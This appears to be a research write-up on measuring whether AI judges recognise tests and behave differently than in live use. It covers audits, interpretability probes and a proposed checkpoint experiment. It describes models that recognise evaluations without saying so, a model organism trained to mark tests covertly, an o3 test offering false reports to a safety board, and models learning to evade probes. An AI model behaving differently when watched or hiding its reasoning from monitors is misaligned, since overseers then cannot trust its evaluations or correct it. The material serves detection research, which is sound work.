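A judge that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it does in production, so the operator should check for both. OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Its experiments suggest that this was partly because of what the models thought the evaluation was testing. Models that scored better on the evaluation still tended to do better in production, so it remained useful for comparing models even though it didn't accurately predict how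 each would behave.

Paired prompts require extra verdicts from the judge but no extra expert grading. A large effect is strong evidence that the judge responds to the cue. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because the judge may have taken the plain version for a test as well, or may rely on a clue that the pairs don't vary. Starting from real items makes it less likely that the judge takes the plain version for a test. An effect from an explicit heading doesn't show that the judge can recognise tests without one.

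### Repeating the audit during training

A developer can run the same audit on successive checkpoints to see whether accuracy on test-like items rises above accuracy on realistic ones. OpenAI already tracks signs of misalignment across reinforcement learning steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

Using the same items each time makes the comparison more sensitive. Yang and colleagues compared successive judges with McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. If the later judge newly fails 40 items and newly passes 15, the test calculates how often 55 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is roughly one time in 1,000.

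Tests can still miss small changes in a judge. Successive releases of one company's judges differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant, even though the largest dataset had almost 2,000 items.

A change in measured accuracy may also come from the software around the judge. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with debating judges, the program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first verdict and the last, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate. A late checkpoint that formats its verdicts differently could make a change in accuracy similarly hard to explain.

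Counting how often a judge mentions being tested can't replace measuring its accuracy. In one of the alignment tests that OpenAI ran on o3's checkpoints, the model had the opportunity to give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. Its reasoning about oversight increased over training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Outsiders can seldom run this kind of audit because few developers release their checkpoints. A gap that stays the same throughout training isn't reassuring if it was already large at the first checkpoint.

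### Reading and altering internal activity

A judge can notice a test without saying so, so some researchers look for signs of this recognition in its internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues use two copies of a language model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

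During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A judge's developer could check whether such descriptions mention testing more often for audit items than for live ones. But the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

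Simpler probes can give false confidence. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied the layout of prompts separately from their setting, and concluded that a probe's apparent success may come from recognising a benchmark's layout. The paper tested only one small model and one type of probe. Donnelly and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted their model organism's hidden sign of awareness with an AUROC of 0.97, so a probe that detected only those words would have looked excellent. Four directions built by contrasting test and non-test prompts, including one from Anthropic, had median scores of just 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks.

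Altering the judge's internal activity is a more direct test. A developer could suppress the judge's internal representation of testing, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, while the judge grades items with known answers. If accuracy fell on test-like items but not on realistic ones, recognising tests had probably been making the judge more accurate. If it fell equally on both, the intervention may have damaged the judge's ability to grade. Suppressing random directions equally strongly would help distinguish these explanations. All of this requires access to the model's weights, which most operators don't have.

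Anthropic sees these methods as increasingly necessary but not yet sufficient. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

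### Why training awareness away may only hide it

If a developer penalises a judge whenever its chain of thought mentions a test, the judge can avoid the penalty either by no longer recognising tests or by recognising them without mentioning them. The second may be easier to learn because it requires only a change in wording. OpenAI warns that penalties based on a probe carry a similar risk, since the model may learn to evade the probe.

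The organism built by Donnelly and colleagues, which adds a section sign to its answers when it recognises a test, shows that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the original model mentioned that it was answering a test question 43% of the time. The finished organism did so only 20% of the time, but it added the sign to 99.9% of its answers. The researchers deliberately trained it to keep the sign, so this doesn't show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

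Ordinary development could also select for hidden awareness. OpenAI points out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new evaluations and then work to improve the scores. This process misses any misbehaviour that occurs only when a model is unobserved.

A safer approach is to reward the judge for accurate verdicts on randomly chosen live items, because careless live work would then lower its reward. The developer should also keep some measurements out of training. While models still write remarks it can read, OpenAI is using those remarks to validate other ways of detecting metagaming.

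### The missing experiment

No single design above would show whether reinforcement learning widens a judge's audit-live gap, but a combination could:

1. Take an early and a late checkpoint from one reinforcement learning run and give both the same judging instructions.
2. Collect real grading items on which several experts agree, including errors that occurred naturally.
3. Make two versions of each item, one identical to live work and one with signs of a test. Use several kinds of sign, and add a neutral control.
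4. Have both checkpoints grade every version, score the verdicts against the experts' answers, and calculate how much the gap changed.
5. Repeat the procedure on a model organism with a known gap, and on a similar model without one.

For the last step, researchers could train one judge to be right 90% of the time on items that look like tests and 85% of the time on the rest. They would give a second judge the same amount of training but make it equally accurate on both kinds of item. The method should find a gap in the first judge and none in the second. The trial will be too easy unless the first judge has to infer from the item that it is in a test and avoids saying so in its reasoning.

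The number of items needed in each condition to detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, known as 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680. Other comparisons need more:

| What the researchers want to detect | Items per condition |
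|---|---|
| A fall from 90% to 85% | 680 |
| A fall from 90% to 87% | 1,770 |
| A fall from 90% to 89% | 14,700 |
| A gap that grows from 0 to 5 points between checkpoints | 1,250 |

Only the last row answers the question about training. It needs nearly twice as many items as the first because it combines four measured accuracies, each with its own random error.

These figures assume different items in each condition, so reusing the same items would reduce them. Suppose the early checkpoint does better on the test-like version of 3% of items and worse on another 3%, while the late checkpoint does better on 8% and worse on 3%. If the two checkpoints' differences are unrelated, about 525 items would be enough, with both checkpoints grading both versions of each item. Making items from templates increases the number needed. If researchers make k items from each template, and verdicts within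 a template have a correlation of ρ, they need 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as many items. With ten items per template and a correlation of 0.3, the 680 becomes about 2,500.

Gaps smaller than five points can matter too. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge comparing two versions of a product. The new version truly succeeds on 65% of tasks, two points more than the old one. The judge's ordinary errors would shrink that gain to about 1.7 points. If the judge is also three points less likely to pass good work from the new version, that version's measured score drops by another 1.95 points (65% of 3), and the real improvement shows up as a fall of about 0.25 points.

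Researchers should therefore build organisms with gaps of several sizes and report the smallest gap their method reliably finds. If the method misses a five-point gap they built in, finding no gap in an ordinary judge would be very weak evidence that the judge has none.
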